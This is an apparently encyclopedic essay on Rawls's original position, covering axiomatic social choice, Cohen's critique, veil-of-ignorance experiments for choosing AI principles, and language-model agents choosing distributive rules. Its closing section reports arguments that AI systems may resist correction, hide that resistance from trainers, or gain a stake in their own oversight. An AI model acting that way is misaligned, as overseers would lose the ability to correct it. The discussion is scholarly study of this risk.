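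Some plausible social rules do distinguish the schemes. One judges a scheme by the lowest expected payoff that anyone has, which is 0 under A and 5 under B and C if the years are equally likely. Another averages each year's lowest payoff, which gives 0 for A and B and 5 for C. No original position argument of this form can support either rule. This is awkward for Rawls, because the first rule is very close to his answer to Gustafsson's simplest case.

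In *Original position arguments and social choice under ignorance*, De Coninck and Van De Putte (2022) had already found a related problem with the lexical difference principle, the leximin version of Rawls's principle. Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs had claimed that Rawls's argument really leads to this version. When the state of the world is unknown, the lexical principle has at least four plausible readings, which sometimes recommend different options. An original position argument can support only one of them, and that reading seems the least appealing as a principle of distributive justice. The plain difference principle has three readings, but they always agree, and maximin supports them all. The later theorem helps explain the problem with the lexical principle, since any lexical reading that passes must treat schemes A, B and C as equally good.

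De Coninck and Van De Putte offer three possible lessons. People who trust the original position can reject every rule that violates the two axioms, though they will still have to choose between the rules that remain, including Rawls's and Harsanyi's. People who are sure that A is worse can conclude that original position arguments are a poor test of fairness. Or theorists can change the model so that the chooser keeps his ignorance about who he is separate from his ignorance about the world, which would allow him to distinguish the schemes. (Simply letting him use the labels of the possibilities would go too far, because some argument would then support any social rule whatever.)

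Changing the model is attractive, but De Coninck and Van De Putte leave the details to future work. One difficulty is that a party who cares only about his own share has no obvious reason to care whether a risk of getting 0 comes from the weather or from the chance that he is Ruth. We object to A because it is unfair to Ruth. If the party objects for the same reason, the theorist has put fairness into reasoning that was supposed to be self-interested.

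### The choice among axioms

Leximin follows from one set of axioms and the utilitarian sum from another. Both proofs are valid, so someone who has followed every step still has to decide which axioms to accept. This fits Rawls's remark that "mere proof is not justification." A utilitarian will reject Hammond equity, one of the axioms for leximin, because it already gives priority to the worse-off person whenever two people's interests conflict.

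Unlike a comparison of known theories, the proofs cover every rule that ranks societies by well-being in the required way, including rules that nobody has thought of. Someone who accepts the four axioms for leximin therefore does not have to worry that a better rule of this kind has been overlooked. But they should still ask what the framework leaves out. A libertarian would object to the framework whatever the axioms were, because it lets the labour that Carla put into making the flute matter only through its effects on how well off people are.

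A proof also shows where two views differ. The theorems show that a utilitarian and a defender of leximin who argue about (1, 10) and (2, 5) can both accept anonymity, Pareto and independence, though they may think their dispute is about impartiality or respect for persons. They disagree about whether levels of well-being are comparable and, if they are, whether a worse-off person's gain should always outweigh a better-off person's loss. They can test that last claim on harder cases. For example, leximin ranks (1.01, 1.02) above (1, 1,000,000), and anyone who finds this unbelievable has to give up at least one of the four axioms, most likely Hammond equity.

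## Whether a chosen rule can be a principle of justice

Most critics of Rawls argue that the parties would choose different principles, or that the list of principles they choose from is too short. G. A. Cohen, an egalitarian philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought the parties were answering the wrong question. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he argued that people who ask which rules to adopt may well arrive at sensible rules, but that their choice does not establish what justice is.

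### Rules of regulation

Cohen calls a rule that people adopt for its effects a rule of regulation. A council setting a speed limit, for example, will consider how many lives it saves, what it costs to enforce and whether drivers will obey it, as well as whether it is fair. In Cohen's view, principles of justice are among the considerations people consult when deciding what to adopt, and are not themselves adopted. Estlund (2016) defends Rawls in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position* but calls this distinction powerful.

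Suppose a society has equal numbers of talented and ordinary workers. An ordinary worker earns 4. A talented worker earns 20 with normal effort and 40 with more effort, and the state taxes her to top up an ordinary worker's income. Assume the extra effort is not unpleasant, since Cohen accepts higher pay as compensation for arduous work.

| Tax rate | Effort of the talented | Talented worker ends up with | Ordinary worker ends up with |
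|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Normal | 12 | 12 |
| 30% | Extra | 28 | 16 |
| 45% | Extra | 22 | 22 |

The talented refuse to make the extra effort unless the rate is 30%, so legislators can bring about either of the first two rows but not the last. The difference principle favours the 30% rate, because ordinary workers then get 16 instead of 12. Cohen could agree that this rate is the best policy available, and so a good rule of regulation, but he would still consider its result unjust, because only the choices of the talented prevent everyone from having 22. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024), he compared many such inequalities to ransom payments, since they reward people for doing what they should have done anyway.

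Cohen first argued that talented people who sincerely accept the difference principle would not demand incentives, so Rawls must apply the principle to personal choices as well as to institutions. He later argued that the difference principle is a rule of regulation, because it combines equality with efficiency. Johannsen points out in *Cohen on Rawls* that the later claim undermines the earlier one. If the principle is only a tool for regulating institutions, Rawls is not inconsistent when he applies it only to institutions. Any complaint against talented people who demand incentives would then have to rest on the ideal of equality itself.

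### The argument about facts

Cohen also has a more abstract argument, which he first published in *Facts and principles* (2003). By a principle he means a general directive about what people ought to do. A fact is any other kind of truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The argument has three premises:

1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more ultimate principle, which people could go on holding even if they denied the fact.
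3. This series of explanations cannot go on for ever.

It follows that every principle that rests on facts also rests on a principle that does not. Cohen supports the third premise by saying that few people will believe in an infinite series of principles, and that someone whose reasons never ended would not clearly grasp why she held her principles.

In the tax example, the argument runs as follows:

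1. The tax rate should be 30% and not 40%. The supporting fact is that the talented make the extra effort at 30%, which raises ordinary workers' incomes.
2. This fact matters because institutions should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. That principle does not depend on the fact. If the talented made the extra effort at any rate, it would recommend 45%.
3. Rawls supports the difference principle partly with further facts, for example about whether people would come to support it. These facts matter because institutions should satisfy whatever principles the parties would choose in the light of the general facts.

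The principle in the last step does not rest on the facts the parties consider, and they did not choose it. Choosing principles in light of facts therefore presupposes at least one principle that was not chosen.

Estlund calls this the "unearthed Rawlsian principle" and observes that unearthing it doesn't change Rawls's conclusions. The parties still choose the difference principle for the same reasons, and the tax rate is still 30%. He compares the argument to the problem in Plato's *Euthyphro*. If murder is wrong because God forbids it, there must be a deeper principle that people should obey God, and this principle cannot get its authority from God's commands. The same is true of any procedure that is supposed to settle what is right. Cohen's conclusion therefore fits Dworkin's claim that the contract adds no authority to its premises.

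Cohen thought Rawls was committed to denying the conclusion, because Rawls says a conception of justice must find its support in "the conditions of our life as we know it" or have none. Mandle (2003), in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, replies that Rawls never held the view Cohen attacks. Estlund thinks Rawls's remark could even be a principle of the kind Cohen is looking for, since it specifies which facts matter without depending on them. This seems right. Rawls says in his later work that the parties' procedure is "simply laid out" and that only the principles of justice are constructed, so he accepts that some of his theory is not chosen.

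### Replies to the argument about facts

Several philosophers deny the second premise, that a more ultimate principle always explains why a fact matters. David Miller argues that a fact can be a precondition of a principle without being a reason for it. For example, a principle of promoting autonomy presupposes that human beings, unlike ants, can act autonomously, and Miller sees no need for a deeper principle to connect the two. Johannsen reports that Cohen answered that such a fact determines whether the principle applies, not whether it is justified. Even if Miller is right, his argument gives Rawls little help, because the parties use facts about incentives and stability as reasons for preferring one principle to another, not merely as preconditions.

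Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, argues that it is too easy to produce a principle that rests on no facts. For example, we can turn the tax rule into the conditional "if the talented make the extra effort only at 30%, tax them at 30%." This no longer depends on how the talented actually behave, but it doesn't explain why their behaviour matters. According to the review of Cohen's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cohen's test would count conditionals of this kind as fundamental. The objection shows that a principle can be free of facts without being illuminating, but it does not affect the first steps of the tax example, where the difference principle does explain the choice of rate.

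Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, objects that Cohen's idea of justification is too narrow. In reflective equilibrium, particular judgments can support general principles, as well as the other way around. The philosopher Tom Hurka answered in a comment on the same post that Cohen is talking about explanation. We believe in gravity because we see things fall, but gravity explains why they fall. Similarly, people could discover an ultimate principle through their judgments about cases, even though the principle explains why those judgments are true.

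Hurka's reading protects the argument but leaves Cohen with no special way to reach ultimate principles. Neither facts nor deeper principles can justify them. Cohen says they may be self-evident or need no grounds, without committing himself. In practice he relies on judgments about particular cases and takes much of his egalitarian starting point from Rawls, so he has not derived his principles either. It is also hard to set facts aside with this method, because most of our judgments are about people in familiar circumstances. Cohen finds it bewildering to ask which principles would apply to adults like us who lived for only 24 hours.

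Cureton, in *Justice and the crooked wood of human nature*, gives a more radical reply, that Rawls's theory does not rest on facts in the way Cohen supposes. On Cureton's reading, Rawls starts from models of a citizen and a society. The models describe citizens as having plans of life and being able to cooperate, for instance, but Rawls includes these descriptions because they belong to our moral idea of citizenship. If no real people fitted them, the theory would not apply to anyone, but its internal reasoning would be unaffected.

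This works quite well for the choice between the difference principle and strict equality. The parties need no economic data to see that the difference principle can never leave the worst-off group with less than the best equal distribution would. It works less well for the choice between the difference principle and a guaranteed minimum, where Rawls relies on a conjecture about how poor people would react. Cureton accepts that facts about stability and publicity enter the theory and says that the theory's basic ideas explain why those facts matter, but this is very close to Cohen's second premise.

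Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, do not dispute Cohen's logic. They say that Cohen describes how principles are logically related, whereas constructivists ask how to justify principles while remaining neutral about whether there are objective moral facts. In their view, Cohen could refute constructivism only by taking a position on moral realism, which he wanted to avoid.

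### The practical role of justice

Mason (2012), in *What Is the Point of Justice?*, traces the disagreement to what Rawls and Cohen each think principles of justice are for. Rawls wants them to govern a society. If that is their role, a proposed principle can fail because no feasible institutions could realise it or because it would be too burdensome to live by. Cohen thinks principles of justice need not have this role and may simply be standards for judging how just a state of affairs is.

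Mason grants for the sake of argument that ultimate principles, meaning those not derived from other principles, are not grounded directly in facts. He argues that facts are still relevant to them, because a principle's role can impose conditions that it must meet, and facts determine whether it meets them. Cohen would say that this again confuses justice with regulation. He could also ask why a principle must be usable to be true.

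Whether the comparison is fair depends on what justice is. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, says that for Rawls justice concerns fair terms of cooperation between people who have different values and need one another. Justice in this sense is narrower than what a society should do all things considered. For example, it gives no weight to proclaiming the glory of God. A defender of Cohen can reply that if the parties give up some fairness for stability, they should not call the compromise fair.

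Rawls and Cohen may mean different things by "justice." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rawls means a stringent standard for how people govern their relations, while Cohen means a valuable feature of states of affairs. Cohen's best answer is that people need his kind of justice to choose rules of regulation well. Legislators comparing the 30% and 40% rates may want to know whether the gap between 28 and 16 is a drawback, and how serious it is. If it is a drawback because it is unjust, they are already using a principle that the parties did not select.

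### Whether efficiency is foreign to justice

The argument about facts cannot show that the parties consider the wrong things. As Estlund points out, a principle can rest on no facts and still give different instructions in different circumstances. The principle that people should not hurt one another does this, because what it forbids depends on what hurts. Cohen needs a separate argument, which Estlund reconstructs in roughly these steps:

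1. The parties choose rules by considering everything that might affect people's interests.
2. Some of these effects have nothing to do with justice.
3. So considerations that have nothing to do with justice can determine what the parties choose.

One of Cohen's examples is public compensation for storm damage. If the state pays for all repairs, some homeowners will stop protecting their houses, which is unfair to those who still take care. The state can reduce the unfairness by making everybody pay the first $200. Inspecting how carefully each owner had prepared would reduce it further, but would be very expensive. Cohen thinks the inspections would be the most just scheme, but that the parties would choose the $200 charge to save money.

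Estlund denies that Cohen has established the second step. If the inspections are more just because people should bear only the costs they are responsible for, Cohen is assuming his own view of justice, which Rawls rejects. If Cohen means only that expense is never a matter of justice, he needs to argue for that. The money for the inspectors could have paid for somebody's medical treatment, and that person's claim to it looks like a claim of justice. Justice might be the right way of balancing such claims rather than one of the things being balanced.

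Cohen's case is stronger on stability. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln supported a constitutional amendment to protect slavery where it already existed. Cureton, explaining the appeal of Cohen's view, says Lincoln may have been right to make this concession, but that the difficulty of abolishing slavery did not make it less unjust. Rawls can answer that his parties assume everyone will comply with the principles, so they would not make concessions to slaveholders who refused to. As Estlund notes, this assumption also makes the original position a poor method for choosing real regulations. But Rawls's reply does not fully answer Cohen, because the parties still compare rules by their effects.

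Even if Cohen is right that the parties should ignore some facts, doing so would not lead them to equality. Suppose they must choose between giving two people 5 each and giving one of them 7 and the other 6. They would prefer the second distribution even if they knew nothing about incentives, since each cares only about the person he represents. Cohen thinks the inequality can be a reason of justice for choosing the first, although he allows that other reasons may outweigh it. The parties overlook this reason because of their motives rather than their knowledge.

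Egalitarians, too, disagree about whether it is a good reason. Cohen imagines people who share manna from heaven equally until an extra piece falls on Jane's plot. She cannot move it, so she destroys it rather than have more than the others. Cohen calls her "a remarkably just person". Mandle thinks she may be showing solidarity, so he changes the example to rule this out. If Jane had no contact with the others and could never share anything with them, he thinks destroying the manna would simply be foolish. Mandle's verdict seems better, but people who share Rawls's idea that justice governs cooperation will find it easier to accept than Cohen would.

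### Whether the procedure makes principles right

A procedure can identify a correct result or make a result correct. A criminal trial is meant to identify the guilty, and a jury that convicts an innocent person has made a mistake. In gambling, no distribution of winnings is right in advance, and whatever distribution results from fair bets is fair because of how it came about. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. He wants the original position to work this way, so that "any principles agreed to will be just".

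Pure procedural justice therefore requires interpreting the procedure as what makes principles correct. Rawls draws the same contrast in his later work, where he says that an intuitionist trusts a procedure because it usually gives the independently correct answer, while a constructivist regards a judgment as correct because it results from a reasonable procedure.

Selecting principles from a list is compatible with constructivism, because the parties' choice can make a principle correct even if it was already on the list. Average utility and the difference principle can exist as proposals before either has any authority, just as candidates exist before an election makes one of them mayor. The comparison is imperfect, because an election has to take place before anyone becomes mayor, and nobody has ever been in the original position. Rawls has to say that reasoning about what the parties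 would choose is enough to make a principle correct.

The limited list of conceptions causes more trouble. An election makes the winner mayor even if a much better candidate never stood. If the original position worked like that, adding a conception to the list could change what justice is. Rawls avoids this result if principles are correct because they would be chosen in an ideal choice from all possible conceptions. His comparison of a few traditional theories would then only be evidence of which principles those are.

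On this reading, however, when Rawls doubts that his two principles would come first on a complete list, he doubts that they are the correct principles of justice. If there is no best conception, the ideal choice selects none and so makes none correct. Rawls can instead claim only that the two principles are the most reasonable ones now available. That is enough to support the sufficiency claim, but it is weaker than pure procedural justice.

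Rawls became more cautious about what the procedure does. In 1980 he said that there are no reasons of justice apart from the procedure of constructing the principles. By 1993, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed only that coming from the procedure is enough to make a judgment correct, and he left open whether an independent moral order also exists. Cureton reads him as saying that the procedure represents what is valid without constituting it. This lets people who disagree about the nature of morality use the original position. But if an independent order of justice exists, Cohen can ask why a choice influenced by cost and stability should be a reliable guide to it.

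Reflective equilibrium can also be consistent with pure procedural justice, even though it allows us to reject the parties' choice when it clashes with a firm judgment. A casino that sees a die land on six fifty times in a row can conclude that the die is loaded without believing that some other sequence was the right one. Likewise, a shocking result can be evidence that the theorist has described the parties' situation badly.

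Estlund raises a harder case for anyone who thinks that the procedure makes its results just. Suppose people are incurably bigoted or selfish to some degree, and the parties, knowing this, reject a good arrangement as too burdensome. Full compliance excludes vices that would lead people to violate the principles, but it may leave others in place. Estlund thinks that a conception shaped by such vices would accommodate them in a way that seems foreign to full justice. A constructivist could hide these facts from the parties, but would need a moral reason for doing so that the parties could not supply.

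## Choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance

In the 2020s, researchers adapted Rawls's original position to the choice of values for AI systems, and some tested what real people would choose behind a simple veil of ignorance.

### Gabriel's proposal

In AI research, "alignment" means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Developers need a reliable technical way to build values into a system, and they also have to decide which values to build in.

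In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues against trying to find the true moral theory and program it into AI. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory is the whole truth about morality, since each of the main Western candidates either has some strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Developers who built it in anyway would be imposing their values on people who reject them, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

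Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality. This applies Rawls's later view to machines and, like that view, relies on a moral premise, which is that people are free and equal. A developer who doesn't mind dominating other people has no reason to care whether those people find the principles fair.

He describes three ways to look for fair principles:

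- Overlapping consensus: find principles that people with different beliefs already support, each for their own reasons. His main example is human rights.
- The veil of ignorance: ask what people would choose if they knew neither their position in society nor their own moral beliefs.
- Social choice: combine people's actual views by a fair method, such as voting.

Gabriel thinks these approaches can be combined. He expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe from accidents and misuse, and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. Somewhat more tentatively, he expects them to want opportunities for human control, since they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also object to large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong form of this objection would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. Applied globally, it would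 mean that no AI system would count as aligned until it benefited the world's worst-off people.

These expectations are plausible, but Gabriel reaches them by imagining what people would want, without comparing a list of rival principles. Safety is easy to agree on because hardly anyone opposes it. The distributive principle is much more controversial, and an aversion to large gaps could also lead people to choose a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality.

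He also expects people to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as personal assistants, commercial services and systems that help run hospitals or welfare offices. Rawls would probably agree, since he did not expect his principles for the basic structure to suit every private association.

The way developers build a system may further limit which principles they can choose. Gabriel points out that in reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits theories that tell people to maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories of individual rights. Developers have since trained language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, to criticise and revise their answers using written principles. A written principle can take almost any form, so this method gives developers many more principles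 to choose from, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will follow the one they choose.

### The harvesting experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, turned the proposal into an experiment in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people in five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from separate fields. A random draw decided who got which field, and the fields ranged from sparse to dense. Players earned a bonus that rose with every tree. An AI assistant could add to their harvests, and each participant had to choose, anonymously, which of two principles it should follow:

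- The prioritarian principle told the assistant to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start of the round.
- The maximisation principle told it to collect as many trees as possible. In practice, it then helped the players with dense fields, where there was more to harvest.

Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind the veil and found out afterwards. The other three players were computer-controlled bots, but the researchers revealed this before the choice only in the fourth study.

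Weidinger and colleagues report the veil's effect as odds ratios. If half of the people who knew their field chose the prioritarian principle (odds of 1 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of people behind the veil chose it (odds of 2.6 to 1). The table gives the ratios with their 95% confidence intervals, and its last column covers people who later had a selfish reason to switch principles.

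| Study | Version of the task | People analysed | Choosing the prioritarian principle | Keeping one's choice despite a reason to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions and bar charts | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
| 2 | The same with a larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3 | A live game with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
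| 5 | The principles were called "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the prioritarian principle, and Weidinger and colleagues say that a majority did. The second and third studies are the best guide to the size of the effect because they were preregistered and by far the largest. The ratio of 9.3 in the first study is probably too high.

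In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of what each principle would do but no verbal descriptions, and the veil made no significant difference to their choices. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people may need a description in words before they reason morally about a principle. The word "disadvantaged" may also have pushed people towards one answer in the other studies. The fifth study was small, so it can't rule out that the veil has a modest effect without verbal descriptions.

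### Whether the choices lasted

After the harvest, each participant received a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round. Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in people whose chosen principle had helped them the first time but would not help them in the new field.

In the second study, 66% of the people in this situation who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil stayed with it, compared with only 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among those who had chosen the maximisation principle, 29% stayed with it if they had chosen behind the veil and 33% if they had known their field.

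Weidinger and colleagues call this reflective endorsement and relate it to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They suggest that people stick to a prioritarian choice because the veil made them think about fairness. But the difference between 66% and 30% could arise even if the veil changed nobody's attitude. When people know they have a sparse field, selfish and fair-minded people both have a reason to choose the prioritarian principle. Behind the veil, a selfish person who wants the highest expected bonus will choose maximisation instead. So fewer of the people who choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil will be selfish, and more will stay with it when it no longer benefits them.

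The additional round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to a principle. Reflective equilibrium also requires much more than giving the same answer twice. The result is still useful to someone who wants principles that people will keep supporting. On this evidence, a prioritarian choice is more likely to last if people make it behind the veil than if they know they will benefit from it.

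### Fairness, risk and politics

People might choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil simply because they dislike risk. Weidinger and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire about political views and attitudes to risk. They also asked participants why they had chosen their principle. Raters who didn't know which condition each participant was in then marked the answers that mentioned fairness, equality or equitability.

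In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. People's positions on a liberal-conservative scale accounted for 2.5%, and their positions on a left-right scale for 1%. Mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2%. The other studies had a similar pattern.

The low figures for politics offer some hope that the veil can produce agreement between people with different political views, although a game about trees may not engage those views much. The figure for fairness is harder to interpret because participants explained their choice only after making it. Someone who has just told an assistant to help the most disadvantaged players will naturally call this fair, whatever their reason for choosing it. The comparison between conditions is better evidence that fairness influenced the choice. People mentioned fairness more often behind the veil than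 when they knew their field, and the difference was significant in every study except the fourth.

The result of the fourth study is hard to explain by fairness. The veil made participants more likely to choose the prioritarian principle even though they knew they were playing with bots and so had nobody else to treat fairly. Attitudes to risk accounted for only 8.9% of the variation in their choices, compared with 29.8% for mentions of fairness, although dislike of risk would easily explain the result. Perhaps some people choose fairly out of habit, even when nobody else is affected.

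### How far the experiment resembles Rawls's procedure

The researchers gave participants two principles to choose from, which left out other possible principles. Suppose, for example, that the four players would harvest 2, 8, 12 and 16 trees without help. In one round, the assistant can add 6 trees in the sparsest field, add 12 in the densest, or divide its time equally between them.

| Principle | Sparsest field | Second | Third | Densest field | Average |
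|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Maximisation | 2 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 12.5 |
| Maximisation above a floor of 5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 22 | 11.75 |

Someone who prefers the first row to the second may still like the third best. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, groups could choose an average with a floor, and most did. Weidinger and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend testing mixed principles like this, along with principles of equality, such as spending equal time on everyone.

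The veil was also much thinner than Rawls's. It hid only the participant's field, so people still knew their own politics, values and attitude to risk. This matters because Gabriel's argument is about disagreement over values. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who don't know which field they have can still disagree about the assistant for the same reasons as they would without the veil. The experiment mainly tested whether the veil reduces bias in favour of one's own position, although Google DeepMind's (2023) account of the research presents the veil as a method of finding consensus among people with diverse opinions.

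None of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin held in the harvesting game, because a random draw assigned the fields, every extra tree was worth money, and the worst outcome was a smaller bonus. As Harsanyi would have pointed out, maximisation gave a player with an equal chance of each field the highest expected bonus. The participants who chose the prioritarian principle therefore agreed with Rawls's conclusion without having his main reasons for it. If they chose it because it was fair, they also differed from his parties, who care only about the people they represent.

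Each participant chose alone, without having to reach an agreement. This departs less from Rawls than it seems, because he thinks his full veil makes the parties reason alike, so any one party's choice can represent the choice of all. Behind a thin veil, people still differ in ways that affect their choice, so a majority's choice does not amount to unanimous agreement.

Finally, the question was much narrower than Rawls's. Participants decided how one assistant should distribute help in one round of a game. They didn't have to consider basic liberties, or what the assistant should do if a player asked it to deceive someone. In an interview for PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers called their study "only a part of the puzzle" and hoped to see tests with other uses of AI and in other cultures. All the participants in the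 first study lived in the United Kingdom.

The experiments therefore suggest that when people choose between helping the worst-off and maximising the total, with both options described in words, they are more likely to help the worst-off if they don't know their own position. A developer could reasonably use this as evidence that the prioritarian principle appeals to people for reasons other than self-interest. The experiments don't show that it is the best principle for an AI assistant, or even that people would choose it from a longer list. Weidinger and colleagues say that empirical evidence can inform an answer about what ought to be done but cannot settle it.

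### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel's proposal has since become more general. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two popular accounts of what AI systems should be aligned with: human intentions, and the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both accounts give too little guidance to systems that work in many areas and affect several parties at once, and rest on the wrong kind of justification.

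Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to schedule repairs, and it always puts the tenants who complain least last. The system may be doing exactly what the landlord intends. It may also be helpful to him, honest with everyone and harmless in any ordinary sense, since every tenant eventually gets the repair. But the quiet tenants have a claim to fair treatment, and neither the landlord's intentions nor the standard of being helpful, honest and harmless determines how the system should weigh that claim against the others.

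Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI should be aligned with the principles that result from fair processes. They think this approach meets the standard of public justification that the two popular accounts fail to meet, and yields a fuller set of principles, which can vary with context. The approach also implies that a system can be misaligned in ways people have tended to overlook. The repair system would be a plausible example, because it serves its user well but treats third parties unfairly.

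This resembles constructivism about justice and Rawls's later move from a single conception of justice to a family of conceptions. A choice behind a veil of ignorance could be one of Gabriel and Keeling's fair processes, but so could a vote or a negotiation, and these might yield different principles for the same system. If two fair processes give different answers about which tenant comes first, developers need a reason besides fairness to follow one of them.

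The veil still has a role in this later work. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, which holds roughly that people and machines can use mental shortcuts to approximate what everyone affected would agree to. They suggest revising it to focus on impartial deliberation, so that it could help identify principles for alignment and guide an AI system's own moral reasoning when time is short.

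### Language models behind the veil

If a veil of ignorance is a fair way to choose principles, a developer might be tempted to let AI systems choose them, because they are cheaper than human participants and can repeat the exercise thousands of times. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment on income distribution, comparing groups of language-model agents with 34 groups of students. The students' results differ a little from those of the 44 groups described earlier.

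The agents had role descriptions modelled on the original students. They ranked the same four principles, practised applying them, and then discussed them in turns until they agreed on one or ran out of rounds. Their payoffs were only symbolic. Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from Chinese and American developers and role descriptions in three languages. The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle.

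| Principle | Students | AI groups (main experiment) | Chinese models | US models | English | Mandarin | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Could not agree | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
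| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

In the main experiment, 88% of the AI groups and 68% of the student groups chose the average with a floor. Part of this gap is because more student groups failed to agree. Among the groups that agreed, the shares were 97% and 85%. The individual agents also moved further than the students towards their group's decision.

The Chinese models chose the difference principle (the highest minimum income) in 14 of 33 groups, while the American models chose it in only 4. Nearly half of the Spanish-speaking groups failed to agree on a principle. All the groups had the same list of principles, so the choice depended heavily on which models were choosing and in what language. A developer who wanted machines to select the difference principle could make that outcome considerably more likely through the choice of model.

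The models' agreement with the students is not independent evidence for the average with a floor, because the models have probably learned from many discussions of Rawls, and perhaps of this experiment. Deck and colleagues also warn against assuming that a machine's norms are sound because they match what most people think. A student who doesn't know which income she will get has set aside a real interest, but it isn't clear what the veil does to a language model, which has no income to protect.

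Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might reach "a view from everywhere", because it has no class, sex or nationality for a veil to hide and has learned from the writings of people with many different identities. He doesn't assume that it will. A model that recommends helping the poor might be reasoning as Rawls's parties do, but it might also be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of educated English speakers, or using the inclusive language that its developers rewarded.

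Neuman proposes experiments to tell these explanations apart. Researchers would give a model the same problem with no assigned identity, with an identity such as "rich" or "employer", and behind a veil. In one version of the veil, they would tell the model it has an equal chance of being each person. This would help separate Harsanyi's reasoning from Rawls's, which the human experiments didn't do. Another test would replace familiar groups with invented ones called Orins, Belans and Taves. If the model chooses differently when the groups have familiar names but the same incomes and risks, it is responding to the names.

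He also recommends comparing models before and after developers train them to behave well. This comparison could help explain the gap between the Chinese and American models, which might come from the text they learned from or from their later training.

Neuman wants language models to advise people rather than decide for them, since a model cannot make a distribution legitimate by recommending it. He adds that a model may stop being impartial once it becomes an agent with long-term goals and a role in an organisation. Such an agent could have a stake in rules about its own oversight or replacement. Neuman thinks the veil would then also have to hide from the chooser whether it would be a human or a machine.

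## Objections to fixing machine values by selection, and the alternatives

If an assistant follows the wrong principle in a tree-harvesting game, someone loses part of a small bonus. Developers who use selection to fix the values of a powerful AI system risk much more, so some weaknesses of the method that hardly matter when a philosopher compares theories become serious.

### When every theory on the list may be wrong

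In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses how to choose goals for an AI system far more capable than any human. He points out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Moral opinion has also changed greatly over the centuries, and he doubts that people have now corrected all their serious mistakes. If the system could shape the whole future, giving it the best existing theory might make the remaining mistakes permanent.

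Gabriel responds by looking for fair principles instead of true ones, and the sufficiency claim is a similar defence. But "good enough for now" assumes that people can change the principles later. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order its waiting list, and after a year the staff notice that it gives too little priority to patients who describe their pain poorly. If they can change the rule in an afternoon, some patients will have been treated unfairly for a year, but if the system can obstruct the change, the unfair treatment has no obvious limit.

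Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that many sets of values would give a system a reason to resist correction. A system will usually achieve less of what it currently aims at if its overseers give it a different aim. Punishing resistance during training discourages only the resistance trainers can detect, and may encourage the system to hide the rest.

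The best reply is to give correction priority over whichever principle is selected. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it. Developers of a corrigible system can revisit their choice of principle, roughly as philosophers can repeat Rawls's comparison when somebody thinks of a better conception of justice. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system would stay corrigible. Corrigibility also gives the overseers a lot of power, so a developer who wanted to avoid imposing values on other people would have to limit that power in some other way.

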